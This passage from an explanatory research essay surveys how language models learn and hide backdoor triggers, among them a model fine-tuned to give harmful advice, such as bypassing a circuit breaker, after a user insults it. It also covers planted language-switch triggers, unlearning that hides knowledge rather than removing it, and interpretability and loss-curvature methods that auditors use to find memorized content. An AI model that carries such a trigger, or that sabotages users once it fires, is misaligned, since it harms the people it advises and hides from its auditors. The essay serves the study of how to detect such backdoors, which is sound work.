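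Another model then played a user who wanted advice on twelve problems that the stories did not cover, from medicine to home safety. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude partway through, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. In one example, the assistant gave cautious advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after an insult.

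The insults and the harmful advice were worded differently every time, so the model can't have stored just a key and a value. It seems to have linked two concepts it already had, one for an insult and one for sabotage. The result also held for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, though less cleanly, because that model sometimes gave harmful advice after an insult even without the sabotage stories. It apparently treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice.

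In another experiment, the helpers' body language suggested that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, but they never said so and always gave good help. Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time after stories in which the helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% of the time after stories in which they seemed to dislike them. The preference also spread to tasks that did not appear in the stories. The model chose logic puzzles over suggesting comforting books and films 61% of the time after the "like" stories and 32% after the "dislike" stories.

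Models also attached arbitrary habits to particular kinds of people. In one set of stories, helpful characters talked about bees whenever somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The experimenters also ran it with the animals swapped. Afterwards, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When instructed to be dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive characters' habit, so it had learned both. This result combines the two forms of the objection. Talking about bees is as arbitrary as a founding year, but its trigger is a type of person that the model learned about long before.

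A reference can carry associations that nobody chose. When two groups of helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs and clothes, the assistant picked up the habit of the helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the habit of the other group in 21.7%.

These experiments are limited as evidence about ordinary training because someone wrote the sabotage stories, which made up 1.7% of the data. Simple triggered habits survived when the experimenters mixed the stories with ordinary chat data. But in a model without assistant training, habits from the two competing kinds of character transferred much less when the data looked more like ordinary pretraining text.

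Saxena trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on harmful medical advice alone, with no ordinary data. Every training prompt asked for an answer between start and end tags. On unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as world leader, 12% to 23% of the answers were harmful and coherent with the tags, compared with at most 1% without them.

This fits poorly with the simplicity argument, because all three models learned the condition even though answering harmfully everywhere would have fit the training examples just as well without one. This is probably because the models started out as well-behaved assistants, and fine-tuning changed them only on inputs like the training examples. Starting from such a model, learning to answer harmfully everywhere may not have been the simpler change. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were harmful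 even without the tags. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are too widely spread through a model's general knowledge to isolate.

Saxena also concludes that the models learned the trigger's meaning and not just its wording, but the evidence for this is weaker. One model gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, and 11.2% and 10.0% of the time with two rephrasings. A model trained with the phrase "it looks like a duck" also responded to "it quacks like a duck" and "it's probably a duck". However, the rephrasings all kept the tags and the variants of the duck phrase all kept the word "duck", so a model that had stored a few distinctive words could produce the same results.

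In at least one experiment, a model did not learn the general concept. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a trigger that cited one numbered section of an internet standard. The experimenters expected the model to learn "any technical authority with a section number", which seemed shorter to store than the exact eight tokens, but tests with 42 prefixes showed that it had learned something narrower. The difference may come from the training examples. Training on an exact citation that never varies does not push a model to generalize beyond its wording, while training on a hundred stories with different insults does.

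### What a reference looks like inside a network

Fine-tuning can produce this kind of generalization through a simple internal change. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines small sets of weights added to the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. On several tasks, the added weights shifted the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, in almost the same direction on any text. For a model that had learned to choose safe options, the words closest to that direction included "cautious" and words for "reduction" in several languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represented the concept and that fine-tuning only pushed its activations toward it. This is fairly close to the pointer in Hubinger's and Carlsmith's arguments.

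The same was true for a backdoor. One fixed shift, added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, made the model choose risky options with the trigger and safe ones without it, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The shift may work by making the last token pick up information from the trigger when there is one, though the evidence for this is preliminary. The model also failed a test of whether it could report having a backdoor.

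The pointer picture is still too simple, because a concept seems to have no single address. When Wang and colleagues taught the model that a codename stood for a real function, separate training runs produced quite different shifts. None closely matched the obvious one, from the codename's activations to those of the real function. A shift also consists of thousands of numbers, many more than Carlsmith's 50 parameters, but it could take fewer bits to describe than that count suggests, because many different shifts work.

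If models use stored concepts to generalize from narrow training, larger models should generalize more. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this pattern in 12 models. The spread from narrow harmful training to broad misbehavior correlated with model size at 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed this spread consistently, and those below 70 billion did not. But Saxena's much smaller models showed it too, so the threshold must depend on the test or the training. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in many ways besides having richer concepts.

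Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that how often a trained trait appears in its own domain predicts how often it appears elsewhere, and that this relation is much the same for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread to other domains mainly by weakening the trait itself. But fine-tuning only the later layers kept unsafe behavior strong in its own domain and reduced it elsewhere. Whether training produces a reference to a broad concept or a narrower habit therefore depends partly on which weights it can change.

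### Whether a known concept is easier to find

A goal or trigger that refers to a widely used concept could be easier to find than an arbitrary memorized one, because an auditor could watch the parts of the network that handle the concept. Two studies tested this idea on Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted triggers during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes one model switch from English to French. The phrase is arbitrary, but the response uses a skill the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the triggers depend on many of the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as ordinary language processing does, so an auditor could start with those heads.

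The trigger's signal is harder to see. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a text's language from the activations. After the Latin phrase, the probes still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, because the signal traveled in directions that the model doesn't ordinarily use to process language. So a trigger can reuse components the model already uses for a language without activating its usual representation of that language, at least until near the output.

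A trigger such as rudeness is also hard for an auditor to spot because the concept is active in every rude conversation, including those in which the model behaves well. Any capable model has a concept of sabotage too, so neither concept would look out of place in a list of what the model stores. Only the link between them is unusual, and the list might not show it.

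## How networks recall facts, and why the recall resists explanation

To list what a model stores, researchers need a way to read it out of the weights. They have tried hardest to do this with simple facts about famous people and places. They can describe fairly well how a fact moves through the network, but they can't explain the step that turns a name into an attribute.

### One fact, from name to answer

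Suppose a language model reads "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and continues with "basketball". The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward layers process one token at a time, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the token's numbers by its input weights and sums the products. If the sum is large enough, the neuron becomes active and adds a fixed set of output numbers to the list, scaled by how active it is.

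In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that these neurons work as a memory. A neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain texts, and its output weights are the value it adds when the key matches.

To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model first has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", since many people share each name. Attention in the first layers copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The next feed-forward layers use the combination to add attributes of the man, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. The model processes text from left to right, so "plays the sport of" can't affect which attributes it adds at "Jordan", and it therefore adds many at once. At the last token, "of", attention heads in later layers copy the sport from the position of "Jordan".

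Much of this account comes from work in 2022 and 2023. Kevin Meng and colleagues garbled the subject's name with random noise so that the model lost the answer, then restored the model's original internal values at one layer and one token at a time. Restoring them at the last token of the name, around the middle feed-forward layers, did the most to bring the answer back. Geva and colleagues described how attention in later layers extracts the requested attribute, and Evan Hernandez and colleagues showed that a simple linear formula could often compute attributes from the values at the name.

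### Several mechanisms that add up

The last step turned out to be more complicated than a single retrieval. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied it in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. A model's final score for each possible next token is roughly the sum of its components' contributions, so they could calculate how much each attention head raised the score of each possible answer, and which words that contribution came from.

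On the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads read mainly the name and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Other heads read mainly the question and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is. A third group does both, and the feed-forward layers also raise the scores of many countries. Most of these mechanisms can't answer the question alone, but they all add to Italy's score.

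Chughtai and colleagues tested whether the heads that read the question ignore the subject by replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts, and found that the model did no worse on average. Preliminary evidence suggests that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The heads that read the subject ignore the question. For example, one of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

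This makes a stored fact less like a row in a table, which returns one value for one key. The network returns a sum, and part of that sum would be the same for any building. The question narrows the answer to a country, so the name only has to choose among countries. The misfiring heads bring out stored attributes that nobody asked about, but only when the name is in the prompt, so they can't reveal a trigger phrase that an auditor doesn't already know.

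### Fifty thousand neurons and no explanation

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain the earlier step, from name to attributes, in a 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They also used Pythia 2.8B, and asked it whether each of 1,500 real athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team picked sports because it is hard to guess which one a person plays from their name. Choosing among three sports takes at most 1.6 bits, so all the answers together come to less than 2,400 bits.

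The team removed parts of the network, checked what still worked, and narrowed the lookup to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons. Two attention layers before them combine the parts of the name, and a simple classifier after them can read off the sport. The team then tried to work out how the five layers get from the name to the sport.

One hypothesis was that single neurons recall the sport on their own. For example, a neuron would become active only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present, and then add "basketball". But the neurons that contributed directly to the sport were already receiving input that distinguished the full name from its parts, so earlier neurons must have helped combine the names. Another hypothesis was that the first few of the five layers scramble each name into a unique code, and the remaining layers map the codes to sports. A classifier should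 then find no trace of the sport in the codes, but classifiers identified it more and more accurately as the name passed through these layers. The team rejected the strict version of this idea but thinks a looser one may be partly true.

The team essentially gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work. It also trained small networks to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels. The researchers knew all the data for this task, but they found these networks no easier to interpret.

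The small number of athletes may have been part of the problem. With 50,000 neurons and only 1,500 facts, many explanations could fit, and the team lists this as a weakness. Pythia presumably uses the same neurons to recall many other facts that the experiment did not include.

### The argument that there is nothing to find

Google DeepMind's team then argued that the failure was unsurprising. Their argument concerns pure memorization, where the examples already seen don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help you guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

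The inputs to such a task have features specific to one example, such as "is Michael Jordan", and features that many examples share, such as "first name is George". If a shared feature helped to predict the answer, anyone could use it to make better guesses about new examples, and the task would not be pure memorization. So by definition, no relevant shared features are available to a network doing pure lookup. ("Plays basketball" is a shared feature, but it is the thing the network has to look up.)

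The argument also assumes the standard way of explaining a computation, breaking it into simple operations whose intermediate results mean something. An image classifier, for example, may detect a vertical edge, a feature many images share, on the way to recognizing an object. In pure lookup, an intermediate result can represent a shared feature that doesn't affect the answer. The team found such features in Pythia, where "first name is George" persists through all five layers. Any other intermediate result can only be a mixture of features that belong to individual examples. A neuron might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other values for everyone else, and the athletes with high activations would have nothing in common.

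The only exact description of that neuron is the list of its values, so the neuron is a small table covering all the athletes. The network's output is a sum of such tables, and training has set their values so that they add up to the right sport for each name. By this argument, the only complete explanation is the full list of names and sports.

One can describe any network as a lookup table if its set of possible inputs is finite, even a network that recognizes handwritten digits. But a network that generalizes usually also has a more useful description in terms of features such as edges, and a network doing pure lookup does not.

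The conclusion rules out only one style of explanation. The team suggests looking for structure in how the lookup is organized, for example whether each neuron weakly predicts the answer and the network adds up these predictions. But when an experiment refutes one such hypothesis, there are always similar ones left to test. Researchers could instead study why the network gives an answer, rather than how, by tracing the answer back to the training text. A lookup table may also be a perfectly good explanation of memorized facts, as ARC argues.

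A table helps someone find a hidden trigger, though, only if it includes the trigger. Listing 1,500 athletes is easy, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, and any of them could be the trigger. Someone who understands a general mechanism can predict its behavior on untested inputs, but a partial table of arbitrary facts doesn't help anyone predict the missing rows.

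The team recommends treating the early layers as a sealed unit that turns names into attributes, and studying how later layers use those attributes. It acknowledges that without knowing how the lookup works, it is hard to check that you have found every fact the unit can add. Measuring how much of the model's performance on typical text the known facts account for would be a partial check. It would reveal a missing set of common facts, but not a trigger.

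### Memorization with rules of thumb

Few real tasks are pure memorization. Google DeepMind describes a middle category, such as forming English plurals, in which earlier examples help somewhat but perfect accuracy still requires memorizing. Two kinds of fact can also help predict each other. In one of the team's examples, a point's color and shape don't follow from its position, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points nearly always crosses. It should therefore be possible to memorize color and shape together more efficiently than separately.

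Facts about athletes partly follow patterns. A player's sport, team and league go together, and the cultural origin of a name gives a weak hint about the sport. A classifier that sees only the last token of the name can beat an uninformed guess. Researchers can reasonably look for these shared features inside the network. The argument still applies to the exceptions that the patterns get wrong.

The argument therefore applies better to some stored items than to others. A model can narrow down the founding year of a Nebraska town from the town's location, so its lookup could have at least one meaningful step. The argument is strongest for a random phrase paired with an unrelated response, because nothing in the phrase helps the model narrow down the response, and a network that stores the pair has to do so by pure lookup.

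### Where a fact sits

Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights of a single feed-forward layer, for example making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This suggested that each fact might be stored in a particular part of the network. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues looked for facts at a finer scale, in "knowledge neurons" that each help to express a particular fact. If facts were generally stored this way, an auditor could check the locations one by one.

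Later evidence mostly suggests that storage is gradual and spread out. In Pythia, the *Fact Finding* team couldn't trace the athletes' sports to particular neurons, or even to one layer. A classifier already did better than chance on the model's initial numbers for the name tokens, and it improved smoothly across the five layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

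Changing a model's answer by editing one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer, because contributions from several layers add up. Suppose that ten layers each add one point to the score for Paris when the model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is. An edit that adds 15 points for Rome in any one of those layers will make the model answer Rome, while all ten contributions to Paris remain. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers where Meng and colleagues' method located a fact were almost no guide to which layer was best to edit.

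Unlearning, which trains a model to forget something, has a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In one case study, they concluded that unlearning that generalizes seems to work through something like a backdoor. So a model may still hold a fact it fails to recall, or a planted response it never shows in testing.

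### Facts stored as a map

When facts depend on one another, a network may store them in a way that doesn't resemble a table. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Its main graph looks like a railway map on which many separate lines run out from one capital and the stations have arbitrary names.

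The model memorized which stations are next to each other. It also had to learn a harder task, naming the first stop out of the capital on the line that ends at a given station. Training included the answers for three quarters of the lines, and the test used the rest. On lines of up to ten stops, in graphs of up to 50,000 stations, the model did far better than chance on lines it had never seen as a whole, and in some cases got every one right.

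This is hard to explain if the model stores a table of neighbors. Starting from the last station, it would have to look up the one before it, then the one before that, and so on for up to ten steps, while training corrects only the final answer. The time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the line.

There are two ways to store the links. In the usual picture, each station u has an arbitrary code Φ(u), and a separate table W records the links, so the model's score for v as a neighbor of u is

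score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory, no separate table is needed, because the codes themselves hold the information:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Training arranges the codes so that linked stations lie close together. This also brings stations on the same line close together, even if no training example mentions both. The model can then find the right first stop in one step, by picking the first stop whose code is closest to the last station's. The trained models had this arrangement, including those that had memorized only the links and were never trained on the harder task.

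The obvious explanations don't account for why training ends with the map. The same architectures can store the links as a table, and they do when the researchers freeze the codes at their random starting values. A table is also easier to find, since gradient descent with a wide model found one in two steps on small graphs, while the map took about a hundred. Nor is the map always shorter, because for graphs with about as many links as points, the table takes either the same number of bits or at most twice as many. When the two are equally long, a preference for short descriptions can't explain the result. The first premise of the simplicity argument doesn't cover ties, and here some other preference seems to determine which one the model learns.

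Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain part of this preference using a much simpler two-layer model, which tends to keep the broadest patterns in the links and discard the fine ones. They leave open why deeper models behave the same way. The maps in transformers were also less tidy than those in the simple model, and the researchers conjecture that transformers combine the map with some ordinary lookup.

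A planted phrase would probably sit in the part of a model's memory that works like a table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that the table picture is enough to explain how transformers handle unconnected facts. The founding years of different towns are largely unconnected, and an odd phrase that occurs nowhere else in the training text is connected to nothing. A map would be a worse hiding place because its entries depend on one another, so changing one link can disturb others. The researchers suspect that this makes such knowledge hard to edit or unlearn cleanly. Their evidence for reasoning over a map also comes from artificial graphs, not ordinary language.

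The map matters more to the raw-material form of the objection. A model with the railway map could refer to "any station on this line" in one step, although no training text listed the line's stations. A short trigger could use this relation, but the same trigger would be much harder to express in a model with only a table of neighbors.

Language models can learn to answer questions using facts they memorized by rote. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had models memorize invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then briefly trained the models on some of the same pairs with a real question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" A model with 1.5 billion parameters memorized 100 pairs for each of five relations. After one pass over 50 of the pairs with a single wording of the question, it answered new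 wordings correctly 76% of the time.

The model had attached a meaning to the token, and that meaning also applied to pairs left out of the second stage of training and to questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The meaning generalized better when the model had memorized the pairs more thoroughly. Inside the network, the memorized facts had gradually formed clusters during the rote stage, before they meant anything. Wu and colleagues point out that someone could use the same method to give harmless memorized facts a harmful meaning. This would need few extra bits, because it redefines one token and leaves the stored pairs unchanged.

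### Readable neurons

When *Fact Finding* was published, many researchers believed that single neurons were the wrong place to look for meaning. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, and the leading theory, called superposition, was that it packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A 2023 OpenAI project that tried to explain individual neurons found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

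In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mistaken. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. One neuron, for instance, responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other sea voyages and the steam engines of the time. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

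Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this in a related Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. For each piece of text, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would become active in a given passage or a random one. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

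In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. On each token, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron has a clear description, 286,000 descriptions for one token are not much use to a reader.

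A small rise in average loss is also a poor test of whether facts survive. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 bits per token, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058 bits. If some town's founding year comes up once per thousand tokens, and knowing it saves 9 bits, then knowing all the founding years saves an average of 0.009 bits per token. The model could forget every one of them, and the increase in loss would be less than a sixth of that 0.058 bits. Losing the response to a trigger that never appears in the test text wouldn't raise the measured loss at all.

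Shone and Dunlap come closest to testing stored facts directly. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Breaking a fact usually took many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable.

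One example is a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of what activates this neuron did not mention John. The neuron's output makes its role easy to understand and shows that two unrelated facts can share part of their storage. But the output does not explain why a question about a password cracker activates the neuron, and that link is the part of the fact that a model has to memorize.

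The finding conflicts less with Google DeepMind's argument than it first appears to. John the Ripper is associated with passwords, hacking and Jack the Ripper, so recalling it is memorization with rules of thumb, for which the argument allows meaningful intermediate steps. For the athletes, neurons for basketball, sport and American cities could all take part in the recall, but that would not explain how "Tim" and "Duncan" together activate the basketball neuron. Better methods might explain that too. Pythia and the tools the team used on it date from 2023, so repeating the athlete experiment with newer tools would be a fair test.

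The more arbitrary a memorized fact is, the less related neurons can explain how a model recalls it. Some AI test files include a long random identifier, called a canary string, so that the test's makers can later check whether a model trained on those files. Some language models can recite these strings. Neurons for "identifier" or "test file" might help a model recognize the context, but no related concept predicts which random characters come next. A hidden behavior that pairs an odd phrase with an unrelated response is much more like a canary string than like the John the Ripper example.

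## Separating memorized content from general mechanisms by loss curvature

A canary string has no explanation shorter than the string itself, but an auditor may not need one to know where to look. If a network kept its memorized content separate from its general mechanisms, an auditor could search only the memorized part. The two could share neurons and layers, where most searches for facts have looked, and still occupy different directions in the weights. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to many weights at once. One way to sort directions is by loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

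### Why memorized items look flat on average

Once training has converged, moving the weights a small distance δ in some direction raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature in that direction. A direction is sharp if h is large, so small changes raise the loss substantially, and flat if h is near zero, so the weights can move a long way with little effect on the loss.

Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 sentences, each giving the founding year of a different town. One direction in its weights affects the grammar of every sentence, and the loss on each sentence has a curvature of 1 along it. Each town also has its own direction, which affects only the recall of that town's year. A memorized year is easy to disturb, so the curvature along this direction is 100 for the town's own sentence and 0 for the other 999.

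On that one sentence, the town's direction is a hundred times sharper than the grammar direction. Averaged over all 1,000 sentences, the grammar direction still has a curvature of 1, but the town's direction has a curvature of 100/1,000, or 0.1, so it is ten times flatter. Each town's direction is sharp on a different sentence, so averaging flattens all of them.

Earlier research measured curvature one example at a time and associated memorization with sharpness. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, averaged curvature over a large sample of text and found that memorization is associated with flatness. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes a flat direction as one where changing the weights alters the loss on very few examples.

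The average also depends on how often a fact comes up. A town that appeared in 20 of the 1,000 sentences would have a curvature of 2, higher than the grammar's. Average curvature therefore measures how often, and how strongly, the model's predictions depend on a direction. It doesn't measure whether the content is arbitrary, although for rare facts low curvature and arbitrary content occur together.

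### Estimating curvature in a large model

A full description of curvature needs one number for every pair of weights. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its curvature matrix would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which other researchers developed to speed up training.

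For each token, let a be the list of numbers entering the matrix. Let g be the gradient on the output side, which records how the model's prediction would respond to a change in each number coming out. K-FAC collects two averages over the text and combines them:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

The Fisher information F measures how much the model's predictions change as the weights change, and it serves as a proxy for the average curvature. In the example, A has 16 million entries and G has 100 million, which a computer can easily handle. The method computes gradients on answers sampled from the model's own predictions, so it needs no labels.

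The formula gives a list of weight components. Each pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, and can be read as a rule that pushes the output along u when the input points along v. Its true curvature is the average of (u·g)²(v·a)². K-FAC replaces this average of a product with the product of the averages, λμ, where λ measures how much the output direction typically matters and μ measures how active the input direction typically is.

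The K-FAC shortcut is least accurate for rare items. Suppose both factors equal 10 on one sentence in a thousand and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is 100/1,000, or 0.1, but K-FAC gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. In a real network the output direction usually serves many facts, so the error should be smaller, but K-FAC always makes a rare pairing of input and output look flatter than it is. That probably helps the method separate rare content from the rest.

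Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens to apply K-FAC to the feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and public training text. They then compared text that the model could recite with text that it could not. At layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions was 23% more active on memorized text, and the sharpest tenth was 26% more active on ordinary text. The bands in between followed this trend in order of curvature. Sorting the directions by singular values, a standard method that uses only the weights, did not give a consistent order.

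In image models, more weight decay generally made this separation clearer, with a large jump around the usual setting. So the pressure toward small weights that supports the simplicity argument also seems to separate memorized content from the rest.

### Cutting out the flat part

Merullo and colleagues next removed the flat components and tested what the model could still do. In layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32, they edited the two of the three feed-forward matrices that determine which neurons become active. They kept the sharpest components, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

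The main test used passages from the training text that the model could continue word for word, with 64 tokens as the prompt and the next 48 as the answer. The edit reduced exact recitation of these passages from 99.9% to 3.4%, and of a separate set of famous quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. For comparison, BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off, reduced recitation of the training passages to 6.0%. However, the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations, none of which were on the list.

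The edit does not need a list of passages to forget, but the team used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to cut.

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which is about 0.26 extra bits of loss per token. In the previous section's example, forgetting every founding year added 0.009 bits per token, so the edit must have removed much more than obscure dates.

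Some abilities suffered far more than others:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Evaluating true-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% | Trivia with a Wikipedia article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | Trivia without the article: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | School word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
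| Recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

The two trivia rows are the most informative comparison. The edited model could find an answer in a supplied passage nearly as well as before, so it had mostly lost the stored answers rather than the ability to understand the questions.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. The team tested 26 kinds of factual relation and ordered them by how often their subjects and answers occur together in text. The ordering is approximate because it comes from an older model trained on different data. Accuracy on the common relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by a few points at most. On the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it dropped 78%. The thousand-sentence example predicts this pattern, because a fact that comes up more often contributes to the average more often.

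The same thing seems to happen with wording. The edited model still continued the opening of the US Constitution correctly. Given the first words of the first *Harry Potter* book, it reached "Privet Drive" but then placed the street in London. Prompted with a verse from Matthew about a wedding "furnished with guests", it wrote that the wedding hall was filled with guests, which keeps the meaning but not the exact words.

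An image classifier allowed a cleaner test, because the researchers could choose which labels were arbitrary. They trained it on photographs after giving 10% of them random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing. The edit cut the share of these photographs on which the classifier gave the random label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share on which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, although the training data did not include the true labels for these photographs. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A classifier trained without random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

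### Arithmetic on the memorized side

Arithmetic is the exception. The edit damaged it more than it damaged trivia, even though a model that can calculate does not have to store the answers.

The damage was also narrow. On a word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. On a hard multiple-choice exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. BalancedSubnet, which targets particular passages, left scores on the same mathematics exam almost unchanged, so a model can stop reciting memorized text without losing arithmetic.

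One explanation is that models do arithmetic by combining many simple patterns rather than applying a single general rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers, and they matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to the remainder when the answer is divided by a particular number, or to the size of one of the inputs. Combining a neuron for 150 to 180 with one for answers ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and one more rough pattern could be enough to identify 158.

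Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and classify it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. Each heuristic is useful for many arithmetic problems that the model has never seen, so it is not a memorized answer. But it is useful only for a narrow range of problems, and about 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations were important only for that operation.

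Later work complicates this account. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use many of the same neurons whether a problem appears in symbols, in words or as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position in a wide range of models, which looks more like an organized procedure. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research in which Llama-3.1-8B reused one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times.

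If those findings are right, the curvature result needs a different interpretation, and the thousand-sentence example suggests one. Most text contains no sums, so even a perfect mechanism for addition would affect few of the 20 million tokens in the sample. Its curvature would be low for the same reason as it is for a fact about an obscure town. Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions behind arithmetic could be precise and sophisticated structure, not just narrow tricks.

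On either account, curvature separates structure that a model uses often from structure that it uses rarely, rather than data from algorithms. A fact that appears constantly in text can fall on the sharp side, and a general procedure for rare occasions can fall on the flat side. An auditor therefore can't assume that everything flat is a memorized fact, or discard it as harmless.

### How clean the line is

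Merullo and colleagues had to approximate the curvature. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated it exactly for each layer, which is feasible in small models. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to a standard collection of 50,000 photographs, and trained a small classifier until it labeled every image correctly.

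In the first layer, keeping only the 45 sharpest directions gave nearly full accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as directions were restored, so the two were not separated. This difference between layers is consistent with the need to search for the right layers in the language model.

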